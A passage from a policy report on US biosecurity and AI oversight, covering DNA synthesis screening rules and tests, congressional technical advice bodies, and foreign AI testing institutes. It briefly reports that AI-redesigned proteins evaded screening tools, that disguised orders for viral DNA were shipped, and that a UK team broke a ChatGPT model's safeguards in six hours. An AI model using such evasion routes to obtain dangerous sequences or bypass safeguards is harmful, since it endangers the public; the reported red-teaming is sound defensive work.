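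The best argument for a separate agency is independence. NIH funds research, which may make it reluctant to stop a promising project. The CDC helps manage the program that regulates high-containment laboratories, but it also runs such laboratories itself. A single agency could also apply one set of definitions and bring scarce experts together.

The 2026 review body achieves only part of this. The policy calls it an "independent third-party" body, but the funding agencies set it up and its members can include government officials. Members must be free of conflicts of interest, and their names will be available. The body only makes recommendations and has no authority over private research.

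A new agency would also have drawbacks. Moving the Select Agent Program could disrupt inspections that seem to work fairly well, and a regulator less involved in research might understand new experiments less well. Merging offices also would not give any agency authority over a private company working with an unlisted virus. Congress would have to grant that authority by law, and it could grant it to the existing program. Extending oversight to such companies probably matters more than which agency carries it out.

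The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created, proposed a different kind of central office in its April 2025 report, *Charting the Future of Biotechnology*. A National Biotechnology Coordination Office in the Executive Office of the President would set strategy and coordinate the many agencies that fund, use and regulate biotechnology. The report was mainly about competition with China and called for at least $15 billion in federal spending over five years. The office could settle disputes between agencies over definitions, but it would also be responsible for promoting the industry, so it would be a poor substitute for an independent safety regulator.

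The commission's workforce proposals are more directly useful for oversight. The commission wanted the Office of Personnel Management to provide biotechnology training across the government and Congress to make sure agencies had people who understood both biotechnology and national security. Training could help a grants officer recognize a project that needs expert review, but agencies would still need experienced biologists to do that review.

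Congress adopted some of the commission's ideas in the defense act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025. The act restricts federal business with certain foreign biotechnology companies and requires the Pentagon to set up an office to manage its biotechnology work. It does not create the White House coordination office, which Congress had considered in a separate bill, or an independent biosafety agency.

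## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Even a laboratory that escapes federal review usually has to get its DNA from a supplier. Synthesis companies make DNA and RNA, together called nucleic acids, to order. A customer submits a sequence online, written in letters that stand for the molecule's building blocks, and receives the molecule in the mail. Most buyers are drug companies, universities and contract research firms, which use these molecules for things like vaccines, diagnostic tests and routine experiments.

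An order can also be an early sign of danger. In 2002, scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook reported that they had made working poliovirus from synthetic DNA, without starting from live virus. The Select Agent Program's locked freezers and registered laboratories are less of a barrier if someone can build a pathogen from its published sequence. Doing so still takes considerable skill, and almost everyone who orders a dangerous organism's DNA has a legitimate research purpose. But the company that receives the order can check it before shipping the DNA.

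### How a company checks an order

Screening software compares the ordered sequence with databases of known genes, including those of regulated pathogens and toxins. It also works out which protein the sequence would produce and compares that. If the closest match is on a list of concern, the software flags the order.

The company also checks the customer. Under the protocol of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an industry group formed in 2009, members compare customers' names with government watch lists. Anyone who wants DNA from a regulated organism has to explain the intended use, and the company independently verifies their identity. A human expert then accepts the order, accepts it after further checks on the customer, or rejects it. Federal guidance tells companies to contact the FBI if they cannot resolve a concern. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid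 screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces these steps back to software that one small company began testing after the anthrax letters of 2001.

An expert has to review flagged orders because dangerous orders are so rare that most flags are false alarms. Suppose a company receives 10,000 orders, ten of which contain a sequence of concern. Software that catches 95% of such sequences and wrongly flags 3% of harmless orders will flag nine or ten of the real matches and about 300 harmless orders. Staff have to review all of them, and even the customers behind the real matches will probably be legitimate researchers.

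Screening costs money, and the falling price of DNA leaves manufacturers less to pay for it. In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers proposed a cheaper system that compared orders only with a preselected list and used no human analysis. Critics objected that many firms already did better, and the manufacturers withdrew the plan within months. Free software has since lowered the cost. One system, SecureDNA, compares orders with its database while both are encrypted, so customers do not have to reveal their research and nobody can use the database to look up dangerous sequences.

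### Voluntary guidance and self-attestation

In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* used an invented company name to order a tiny, harmless piece of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a house in London. The story embarrassed the industry. The same year, a federal advisory board recommended common screening standards and making research funding conditional on buying from sellers that met them.

The government took 18 years to follow the second recommendation. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued its first guidance in 2010, but following it was voluntary even for scientists with federal grants. Most companies seem to have followed it anyway, according to a 2015 report by the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genetics research center. HHS (2023) widened the guidance to cover everyone who supplies or uses synthetic nucleic acids, and recommended that screening eventually extend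 beyond regulated organisms to any sequence known to contribute to disease or toxicity.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (April 2024) called for "verifiable" screening, and researchers with federal life sciences funding were to buy only from sellers that followed it. But sellers vouched for their own compliance. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Manufacturers* (2024), a compliance guide for companies that make synthesis machines, explains that a company could post a statement on its website or give one to the customer and the funding agency. In one such statement, Eurofins Genomics' *US Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Compliance*, the seller "self-attests" that it complies. The statement would not show a funding agency how well Eurofins' screening worked.

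The first stage of the framework was planned for April 26, 2025, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Nine days later, President Trump signed the order that suspended dangerous gain-of-function research, which also gave the science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The deadline passed in August 2025. Sellers still had no revised or replacement standard in September 2026, when a notice on ASPR's web page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* said an update would follow once the new framework was available.

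### The policy of November 2026

The White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on November 5, 2026, 15 months late. It takes effect in stages over 340 days, so it will not fully apply until October 2027.

Like the 2024 framework, the policy applies to people and institutions that receive federal life sciences funding. They will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and synthesis machines from "Adherent Suppliers". These suppliers must use a verified screening system to check every order of at least 50 nucleotides, down from 200 in the first stage of the 2024 framework. They must also verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

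The biggest change is who checks the screening. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide from a research-compliance training company, NIST will write the standards and verify screening systems against them. HHS, working with the Agriculture Department, will keep a public list of approved suppliers. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, adds that NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern and red-team both screening systems and suppliers. Verified screening systems will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, so a seller can no longer quietly drop a suspicious order to avoid trouble with a customer.

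The penalties are similar to those under the gain-of-function policy and apply to the buyer. A seller that fails its checks can lose its federally funded customers, which would be a sufficient penalty for many companies.

Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but he doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much so quickly. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of *Science*'s reporting, also relays a concern from Kevin Esvelt of MIT that the policy will create a great deal of work for biosafety officers. Endy's doubt is well founded, because the policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding" and the agency lost many employees in 2025. If NIST is late with its standards, suppliers will have no verified screening systems to use, and the requirement to buy from approved suppliers will either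 be delayed or leave laboratories with very few suppliers to choose from.

### How well screening works

NIST has already begun testing screening tools, through a program separate from its AI center. Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues built a set of sequences based on current screening recommendations and sent it, without the answers, to the developers of several tools. Every tool caught more than 95% of the sequences of concern and classified more than 97% of all the sequences correctly. Most disagreements involved a single tool and came from differences in method or in what the developers counted as a sequence of concern.

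Many genes in dangerous organisms perform ordinary functions that harmless relatives also need, so experts can disagree about whether an order for one of them should be flagged. *Progress Prospects on a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* describes how four tool developers compared their results on three groups of controlled organisms. They had to settle conflicts through discussion because the regulations did not make clear how to classify some of the sequences. A single official list from NIST would remove much of this disagreement, though not the scientific uncertainty behind it.

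Screening tools look for resemblance to known sequences, but AI design software can propose proteins that might function like a natural one despite having a different sequence. A 2025 study in *Science*, led by Microsoft researchers, tested four screening tools on such proteins. The researchers used AI software to redesign 72 proteins of concern, producing more than 70,000 variants, and the tools missed many of them. Developers then updated their software, and the updated tools caught on average about 97% of the variants that the researchers thought most likely to work.

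The quick repair is encouraging, and it happened because the researchers told the developers about the weakness before telling the public. But the researchers worked entirely on computers and made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the variants, caught or missed, would have been harmful. Design software has also improved since then, so developers will have to keep repeating the test that produced the 97% figure.

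In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) cite the *Science* study to argue that rules based on fixed lists could quickly become obsolete. They prefer standards like those NIST has been developing, which are based on what a screening tool can detect. This is the right direction, but progress may be slow. In 2010 the National Academies concluded that scientists could not yet predict from a sequence alone whether an organism would cause disease.

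A company with good screening software can also still ship a dangerous order. In a test made public in 2024, researchers at MIT, with the FBI's approval, placed disguised orders for pieces of a dangerous virus, and 36 of 38 companies shipped them. The test covered the whole process, including how staff treat a customer, which a test of software alone leaves out. Because the researchers were trying to fool the companies, the result does not show how often ordinary screening fails.

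Since August 2025, NIST has run a monthly test with MITRE and two nonprofits that make screening tools, SecureDNA and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science. Each partner receives 1,000 sequences, of which 200 should be flagged, 200 should not, and 600 are ungraded. DNA sellers can also take the test. The test is an inexpensive way to notice when a tool has fallen behind, but sellers know they are being tested. The red-teaming planned under the new policy should therefore be more informative than anything NIST does now, if some of it is unannounced.

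The funder Sentinel Bio's goal is that by 2030, 90% of sellers will correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests of this kind, and more than 80% will screen both orders and customers. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, say that a person with bad intentions should not be able to work out which sellers are weakest, which limits how much NIST should publish. NIST could report results for the industry as a whole and tell each company its own.

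### Private buyers, machines and foreign sellers

*A risk-based framework* estimates that about a quarter of research on human pathogens in the United States has no federal funding. A seller with both federally funded and private customers may well screen everyone, since running two systems is inconvenient, but no federal rule requires it to. A seller with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Trump's 2025 order aimed to extend screening to research without federal funding. The new policy says only that agencies should implement it in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", and NTI points out that nothing in the text enforces this.

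Benchtop synthesizers make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, so no company receives an order to screen. The 2024 framework covered the sale of these machines. The 2026 policy goes further and in effect requires manufacturers to build screening into the machines, which must block any job that a verified screening system has not authorized. It allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked.

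This should work reasonably well for new machines, but not for those that laboratories already own. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy machines back. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins raised this concern and a broader one, that concentrating on synthetic DNA leaves open other routes to a dangerous pathogen. Gronvall supports screening but would also spend more on vaccines and on preparing hospitals, which would help in a natural pandemic too.

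Many companies outside the United States sell synthetic DNA, and it is hard to tell which of them screen orders. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known providers worldwide have screening that an outsider can identify. Some of the others may screen without advertising it. China has no national screening rule, but two of its major sellers, BGI and Tsingke Biotech, belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and attest that they screen.

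American rules reach some foreign sellers because those sellers want American customers. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American buyers account for 30 to 40% of synthetic DNA purchases worldwide. A foreign seller that wants federally funded customers will have to meet NIST's standards, and once it screens those customers' orders, it may find it simplest to screen everyone's. They therefore think domestic regulation could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. That estimate depends on a rule for the whole American market, which does not yet exist, and such a rule would not reach foreign sellers that serve only customers elsewhere.

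Other governments could cover part of the remainder. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed mandatory screening, with audits and fines of up to 5% of a company's annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt it in 2027. Britain has voluntary guidance. A bill in New Zealand has stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms.

### Bills to make screening mandatory

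The main Senate bill is S. 3741, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced on January 29, 2026. It would put the Commerce Department in charge and direct it to write binding rules. Sellers would have to screen both orders and customers, according to Bergeson and Hutton's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). The bill also covers companies that make synthesis machines.

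Under the bill, Commerce would have much stronger powers than any agency has now. Sellers would undergo a conformity assessment, in which an assessor confirms that a company meets a standard, followed by audits. PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, a third-party summary, lists maximum civil penalties of $500,000 for an individual and $750,000 for a company. The bill would also create a "sandbox" in which officials and companies could test rules and standards before they are applied generally.

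The Commerce Department already includes NIST, which can test the screening software, but it would need staff or outside assessors to audit the sellers. ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) suggested that Congress instead clarify that the laws behind the Select Agent Program can also cover DNA synthesis. That program's inspectors understand pathogens but know less about software and online commerce. Commerce seems the better choice if Congress funds auditors as well as rule-writing.

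The House counterpart, H.R. 10197, is also bipartisan. NTI thinks each bill has strengths and wants the sponsors to merge them into one bill that covers every seller, gives Commerce a year to issue rules, and authorizes NIST to test screening systems against AI-designed sequences. A narrower House bill from April 2025, H.R. 3029, would have NIST develop screening standards but would not require sellers to use them. Legislators in New York and California have introduced their own screening bills.

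The industry's largest companies support regulation. Senator Cotton's office lists Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks among the supporters of S. 3741. They already pay for screening and compete with companies that do not, so a universal rule would cost them little and their rivals more. *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, uses this competitive effect to argue for the bill, since companies that refuse to screen would lose access to the world's largest market. Another supporter, Aclid, sells screening services and would gain customers.

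The companies could be right about the danger despite these interests. Scientists, security experts and former White House officials also asked for mandatory screening and record-keeping in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), published in June. But Mehta and Hopkins warn that rules written around large companies' existing practices could shut out small companies. Free screening software and public NIST standards would reduce that risk. Congress could also ask Commerce to show, before the rules take effect, that a small seller can afford to comply.

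Despite broad support, the bill has made little progress. In April, the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, still listed introduction as the Senate bill's only action. The bill will lapse if it has not become law when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and NTI is already aiming for passage early in the next one. Even on that schedule, binding rules would probably not arrive before 2028. Until then, screening private customers remains up to the seller, and a future president could revise or withdraw the policy that covers other customers.

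## Technical advice for Congress

Congress could close several gaps in oversight, such as the lack of any requirement to screen private DNA orders, but members first have to understand the technology well enough to write a workable law. Few have a technical background. From 1972 to 1995, Congress had its own agency for technical advice, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Members now rely on two larger support agencies, their own staff, and fellows paid by outside groups.

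### The Office of Technology Assessment

In the 1960s, Congress got much of its technical advice from the executive branch. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* quotes Senator Edward Bartlett, who complained in 1963 that committees often relied on "the very scientists who will spend the money" if Congress approved a program. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to have its own source of technical advice.

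Six senators and six representatives, half from each party, sat on the board that set the Office of Technology Assessment's (OTA's) policies and appointed its director. The board could issue subpoenas, and executive agencies had to give OTA the information it asked for. OTA's annual appropriation grew from $2 million in fiscal year 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995. From fiscal year 1985, Congress limited OTA to 143 employees, but the office also used many contractors. OTA produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents.

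A study usually began with a request from a committee chair, who could make it on behalf of the committee's senior minority member. The board could also request a study, and the director could start one after consulting the board. OTA's staff brought in contractors and a panel of outsiders early to help define the questions. After the analysis, outside experts reviewed the draft, and OTA delivered the report to the committee. The report set out the options without recommending one, which left the political choice to members. The process could take 18 months or more, though staff also provided briefings, testimony and shorter papers along the way.

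In 1983, when the Reagan administration wanted to give more federal employees lie detector tests, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) reviewed the research and found that it did not establish the polygraph's validity for screening staff. In 1988, Congress barred most private employers from screening job applicants with lie detectors. Labor unions and civil liberties groups also wanted that law, so OTA's review was only part of the reason it passed.

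### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won both chambers of Congress in 1994 after promising a smaller government, and OTA was an easy cut to make in Congress's own budget. Representative Ron Packard, who managed the spending bill in the House, said OTA had "good, solid professionals" but duplicated the work of other agencies. The Senate Republican Policy Committee argued that the Congressional Research Service could probably take over many of OTA's duties. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, written as the closure approached, notes that opponents had raised similar objections before OTA existed.

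Some Republicans defended the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Representative Amo Houghton proposed moving most of its staff into the Congressional Research Service with a budget of $15 million, and Representative Henry Hyde supported him. The Senate Appropriations Committee objected that the merger would harm the research service. Congress instead provided $3.6 million to shut OTA down, and it closed on September 29, 1995, according to the agency's *The OTA Legacy*.

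The claim that OTA duplicated other agencies' work looks weak in hindsight. If those agencies could already do that work, Congress would not have needed to spend much of the next 25 years building a replacement inside GAO, its auditing agency. The National Academies, another proposed substitute, usually gather experts to agree on a recommendation, but members of Congress often want to compare options and decide for themselves.

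The accusation of bias was harder to answer, because Democrats had controlled the House for OTA's entire existence. In 1984 OTA published a skeptical study of President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused OTA staff of trying to discredit the plan, and government weapons experts disputed the study's accuracy. OTA's director asked three analysts to review the study, and they advised him not to withdraw it. Heritage considered the analysts unsympathetic to missile defense, though it thought OTA's quality controls were as careful as those of Congress's other support agencies. The government never built the shield Reagan described, so the study's skepticism has held up well, but that did not make OTA look neutral to the plan's supporters.

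OTA's independence also caused tension. According to the encyclopedia entry *Office of Technology Assessment*, OTA's second director, Russell Peterson, drew up his own list of priorities, from space technology to productivity. This suited OTA's job of giving Congress early warning, but committees wanted help with their current work.

Slowness is the complaint that matters most for AI. Robert Walker, a former Republican chair of the House science committee, said in 2001 that reports too often arrived well after Congress had decided. An 18-month study begun when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 would not appear until February 2027. But such offices can work faster, and Germany's equivalent published a study of generative AI six months after the launch of ChatGPT, according to *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, an article in Transformer, a publication that covers AI.

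### GAO's science team

GAO carried out a trial technology assessment on using biometrics at the border in 2002 and had published 16 assessments by April 2020. In 2019, at Congress's direction, it set up a larger Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team.

GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) reports that the team grew from 49 people in 2019 to a projected 175 in 2025, including 41 with PhDs. By March 2025 the team had published 32 technology assessments and 53 two-page explainers. It also gave Congress more than 90 technical consultations in 2024, which partly answers the old complaint that its advice is too slow. Washington Monthly's *How Congress Got Smart on Tech* (2023) credits the team with probably saving billions of dollars by steering defense programs away from projects based on faulty science.

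GAO's team is larger than OTA's permitted staff, but it also audits federal science programs and writes guides to estimating costs, so their sizes are not directly comparable. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, who has argued for reviving OTA, told Transformer that the team is "better than nothing" but not a full replacement.

GAO's choice of subjects partly supports him. *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, by GAO's acting head, Brown (2026), lists 44 technology assessments finished or under way since 2019. Eight have AI in their titles, including three on generative AI and others on medicine, drug development and natural hazards. Judging by the titles, none is mainly about testing frontier models for dangerous abilities. GAO's work on pathogen research and export controls is more directly useful for oversight, but it mostly examines programs that agencies already run.

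The team's budget depends on political disputes unrelated to science. GAO has accused the Trump administration of breaking budget laws, and House Republicans have twice tried to cut its funding. In June 2025, a House subcommittee proposed $415.4 million for all of GAO, which would have nearly halved its funding, according to Roll Call's *House subcommittee advances Legislative Branch spending bill* (2025). GAO received $811.9 million for fiscal year 2026. Bloomberg Government's *House Committee Advances $7.3 Billion Legislative Branch Bill* (2026) reported that the full House Appropriations Committee approved a bill in May 2026 with $611.9 million for GAO for 2027. GAO officials feared that cuts could eliminate technology assessment altogether, according to *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need for Office* by the Center for Study of Responsive Law, which wants OTA back.

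The Senate opposed the cuts to GAO, and the compromise bill that negotiators released on December 8, 2026, would give the agency $861 million. GAO had planned to shrink even with a budget of that size, requesting enough for 3,210 full-time positions, about 10% fewer than at the end of fiscal year 2024. It has had no permanent head since Gene Dodaro retired in 2025, according to *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts* (Heller, 2026).

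Congress created the science team through instructions attached to spending bills, so the team would be safer if it were established by law. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's draft bill, the *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026), would make the team a permanent part of GAO. The commission released the draft in July and was still looking for members of Congress to sponsor it. A permanent office would still need funding every year, as OTA's history shows.

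### The Congressional Research Service

The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions quickly and in confidence. It has about 596 employees and gives about 75,000 custom responses a year, according to Citizen Portal, a website that summarizes public hearings. Its staff cover every subject Congress deals with, so only some of them work on technology.

The service has tried using AI to reduce its backlog of bill summaries, but its director, Karen Donfried, told a House committee in June that fewer than 3% of the results met the service's standards (FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026)). The service asked for $1.6 million to license better AI tools and hire about five specialists, who would mainly help it use AI but could also help colleagues understand it. The December 8 bill does not fund a related request from the Library of Congress, which houses the service, for about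 $5 million to build an AI platform.

### Fellows and who pays them

Outside groups also lend Congress technical staff. TechCongress places technologists in members' offices, and the Horizon Fellowship places people with expertise in emerging technology in Congress and federal agencies. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, trains mid-career staff through a Conservative AI Policy Fellowship.

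These programs exist partly because Congress can get company briefings more easily than independent advice. A fellow who understands the technology can tell a member what a lobbyist has left out. Transformer reports that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic spent a combined $48.5 million on lobbying in 2025. That total covers many issues besides AI, but it is slightly more than OTA's final annual budget, about $45 million in today's dollars.

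Critics argue that many fellowships have links to the technology industry. In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose main donor had invested in Anthropic, was funding Horizon fellows. It also reported that large AI companies were giving money through a scientific association to help pay for other fellows in Senate offices. The ban on outside pay for executive branch employees does not stop Congress from accepting such fellows.

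Funders can influence fellows without giving them orders. Programs choose which applicants to send, and fellows may hope to work for a company or a foundation's grantee afterwards. Fellows help decide which experts a member meets and which risks a bill covers. Funding from AI companies is a greater concern than funding from foundations, because the companies would have to obey the resulting laws. Foundations usually have less money at stake, but they can still favor one view of which AI risks matter most.

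Banning fellows would worsen the shortage of expertise. Offices could instead disclose who pays each fellow and keep company-funded fellows away from bills that affect their funders. Kosar thinks the programs are broadly positive, especially when fellows stay in government, but asks why Congress relies on private money when it "can just hire" the expertise.

### Attempts to revive the office

Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could reopen the office by funding it and appointing a new board. In 2019 the House voted to give OTA $6 million, but the final spending act left the money out. A bipartisan bill from the same year would have let any member request a study (Martin, 2019, *New Bipartisan Bill Seeks to Revive, Improve Office of Technology Assessment*). That would have answered the complaint that OTA served only a few powerful members, but it might have produced more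 requests than the staff could handle. MeriTalk later reported that Senators Ben Ray Luján, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, had reintroduced the bill, with a House companion from Representative Mark Takano.

In May 2025, 34 House Democrats requested $6 million for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), according to Capitol Hill Citizen (2025). Late that year, Representative Mark Takano's office still planned to introduce a new bill before the current Congress ends in January. Democrats will then control the House, which may improve the idea's chances there, but they would also need Senate support and far more money. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation estimates that an equivalent office would now cost close to $100 million a year. The $6 million requested would pay for a small pilot.

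### Information or people to use it

Congress already receives a lot of technical information. In 2019 the National Academy of Public Administration, which advises governments on management, studied Congress's capacity at its request. It found that the number of committee staff fell 38% between 1981 and 2015. The number of hearings, where members and staff build expertise, fell 63% from the 1979–80 Congress to the 2015–16 Congress. Staff in members' offices were spending more of their time answering constituents.

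For most subjects, Congress has a greater shortage of people who can use information than of information itself. A 200-page assessment changes little if the only person in the office who might read it also handles health care, taxes and the member's mail. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation told Transformer that congressional staff come to him saying, "my boss wants to do something on AI", with no other direction. They need someone to help them work out what to ask.

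The academy therefore recommended strengthening GAO and the research service and creating an Office of the Congressional Science and Technology Advisor, which would help committees recruit technical advisers and watch for emerging issues. The academy did not evaluate reviving OTA, partly because Congress had declined to revive it for more than two decades. Congress has not created the adviser's office, but another draft bill, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026), would. The bill addresses the main shortage more directly than reviving OTA would, because committee advisers work beside the people who write the laws.

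More money for staff may arrive sooner. The House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open* (2026) announced that the December 8 package includes full-year funding for the legislative branch. Nehls (2026), in *Appropriators Offer Much Stronger Leg Branch Bill in CR*, gives the amounts for members' offices, in a newsletter that favors a stronger Congress:

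| What the money is for | Fiscal year 2026 | December 8 bill | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| House members' offices | $850 million | $1,075 million | 26% |
| Senators' offices | $645 million | $814 million | 26% |
| GAO | $812 million | $861 million | 6% |

Committees in both chambers would also get more money, with the Senate's rising by about 13%. Congress had not passed the bill when Nehls wrote, and none of these budget lines reserves money for technical staff. Members could spend the increase on press officers, or on higher pay to keep experienced policy staff. Cost is a poor reason to refuse such increases, because the whole legislative branch receives only about 0.4% of the money Congress appropriates each year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* (2026).

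Frontier AI is a partial exception, because Congress also lacks information about it. The four House members who questioned Lutnick about the Fable restriction in June already knew what to ask. They wanted technical evaluations that the executive branch had not released. Better-trained staff could not have produced those evaluations, since no congressional agency tests frontier models. The OTA statute would help a little, because it still requires agencies to give the office information on request. But Congress would have to appoint people to make the requests, and they would need security clearances to see the NSA's results.

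## AI oversight bodies in Britain, the European Union and two US states

The US federal AI testing center has little money and no power to make companies hand over their models for testing. Britain set up a much larger testing body in 2023, also without legal powers. The European Union gave its AI Office strong powers over AI companies. California and New York have each passed a law that makes the largest developers report to a state office.

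| | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office | California Office of Emergency Services | New York Department of Financial Services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | None over companies | Can demand information, order changes and impose fines (since August 2, 2026) | Receives compulsory reports (since January 1, 2026) | Will receive compulsory reports (from January 1, 2027) |
| Access to models | Voluntary, often before release (October 2026) | Compulsory where necessary (since August 2, 2026) | No right to test | No right to test |
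| Staff | Over 100 technical staff (June 2026) | 145, including 38 in the AI safety team (July 2026) | – | – |
| Tools | Priority use of public computers worth over £1.5 billion (June 2026) | Panel of 60 outside experts (July 2026) | Confidential reporting portal | – |
| Money | £66 million a year (June 2026) | – | – | – |
| Independence | Part of a government department; needs companies' consent | Part of the European Commission | Part of the governor's office | Part of the state's financial regulator |

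Broadly, Britain has skilled staff to oversee AI but lacks powers, while the European Union has powers but too few skilled staff. Both also depend heavily on American companies and the American government.

### How Britain recruited its testers

In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Prime Minister Rishi Sunak that AI was improving faster than even they had expected. Sunak announced Britain's AI Safety Institute that November. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a staff drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies.

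Several of its leaders came from the companies whose models it tests. According to the AI Security Institute, its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The institute has changed directors, as has the American center. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, was interim director in May 2026. By November the institute had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

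Staff below the senior leadership can earn up to £145,000, or about $195,000. The top of the US General Schedule pay scale is almost the same, $197,200 in 2026, so higher pay can't explain why Britain has recruited more people. The New York Times reports that many of the recruits turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies for what some called a government "tour of duty".

The work is probably a large part of the attraction, since few other employers can offer access to unreleased models from several competing companies. The institute also hires foreigners, unlike most of the US civil service. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American, leads the team that attacks models' safeguards. He went there from Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco.

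Recruiting from industry creates conflicts of interest, which can be expensive to remove. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, had invested early in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023, and by May 2026 it was heading for a valuation of $900 billion. A government can't expect many people to give up gains that large.

Computing power is another advantage. In July 2026 the institute warned that cheap tests can underestimate a model's abilities, because a model may solve harder hacking tasks when the tester pays for it to work longer. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes the institute's conclusion that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". Priority access to Britain's public supercomputers makes such tests easier to run. However, the £1.5 billion is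 the value of the whole program, which other researchers also use.

### Whether the budget is eight times larger

In November 2026 the Associated Press wrote, in the story carried by ABC News, that the American center's budget was about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. At the exchange rate The New York Times used in May, the British institute's £66 million a year is about $88 million. The ratio depends on which American figure one uses:

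| American figure | Amount | British budget as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriation for fiscal year 2026 | $10 million | 8.8 |
| Appropriation plus the 2026 share of a temporary loan | $15 million | 5.9 |
| Request for fiscal year 2027 | $27 million | 3.3 |

The claim is therefore about right for permanent funding, but too high for what the center could spend in 2026. The New York Times gives a different British figure, £360 million. That equals about five and a half years of the institute's current budget, so it is evidently a total for several years and not directly comparable to the American center's $10 million a year.

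The gap is about to widen again unless Congress acts. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute on October 24. If the Treasury spread this over four years, the institute would have £96 million a year, almost 13 times the American appropriation.

The same package includes £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will give the lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The lab is separate from the institute, but the gift makes the British government more dependent on two companies that the institute is supposed to test impartially.

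### Getting models without a legal power

Developers agree to share unreleased models with the institute and get help finding and fixing safety gaps in return. In the spring of 2026, Davies' team broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours, told the company how, and worked with it on repairs. The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, so companies have good reason to want its results before criminals find the same gaps.

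In April 2026 this arrangement worked better for Britain than legal powers did for anyone else. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos Preview for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. In June a British minister told the House of Lords that the institute had also received Fable before its release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

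In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the institute until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. An American official said the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners, and gave a second reason: "Because they're American companies". Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1. In AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, a government spokesperson said British testers received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that month.

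The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied against the restriction, and on October 12 the government announced that its testers would keep their early access. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Narayan was "very confident" of testing the latest models. Asked whether the deal would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

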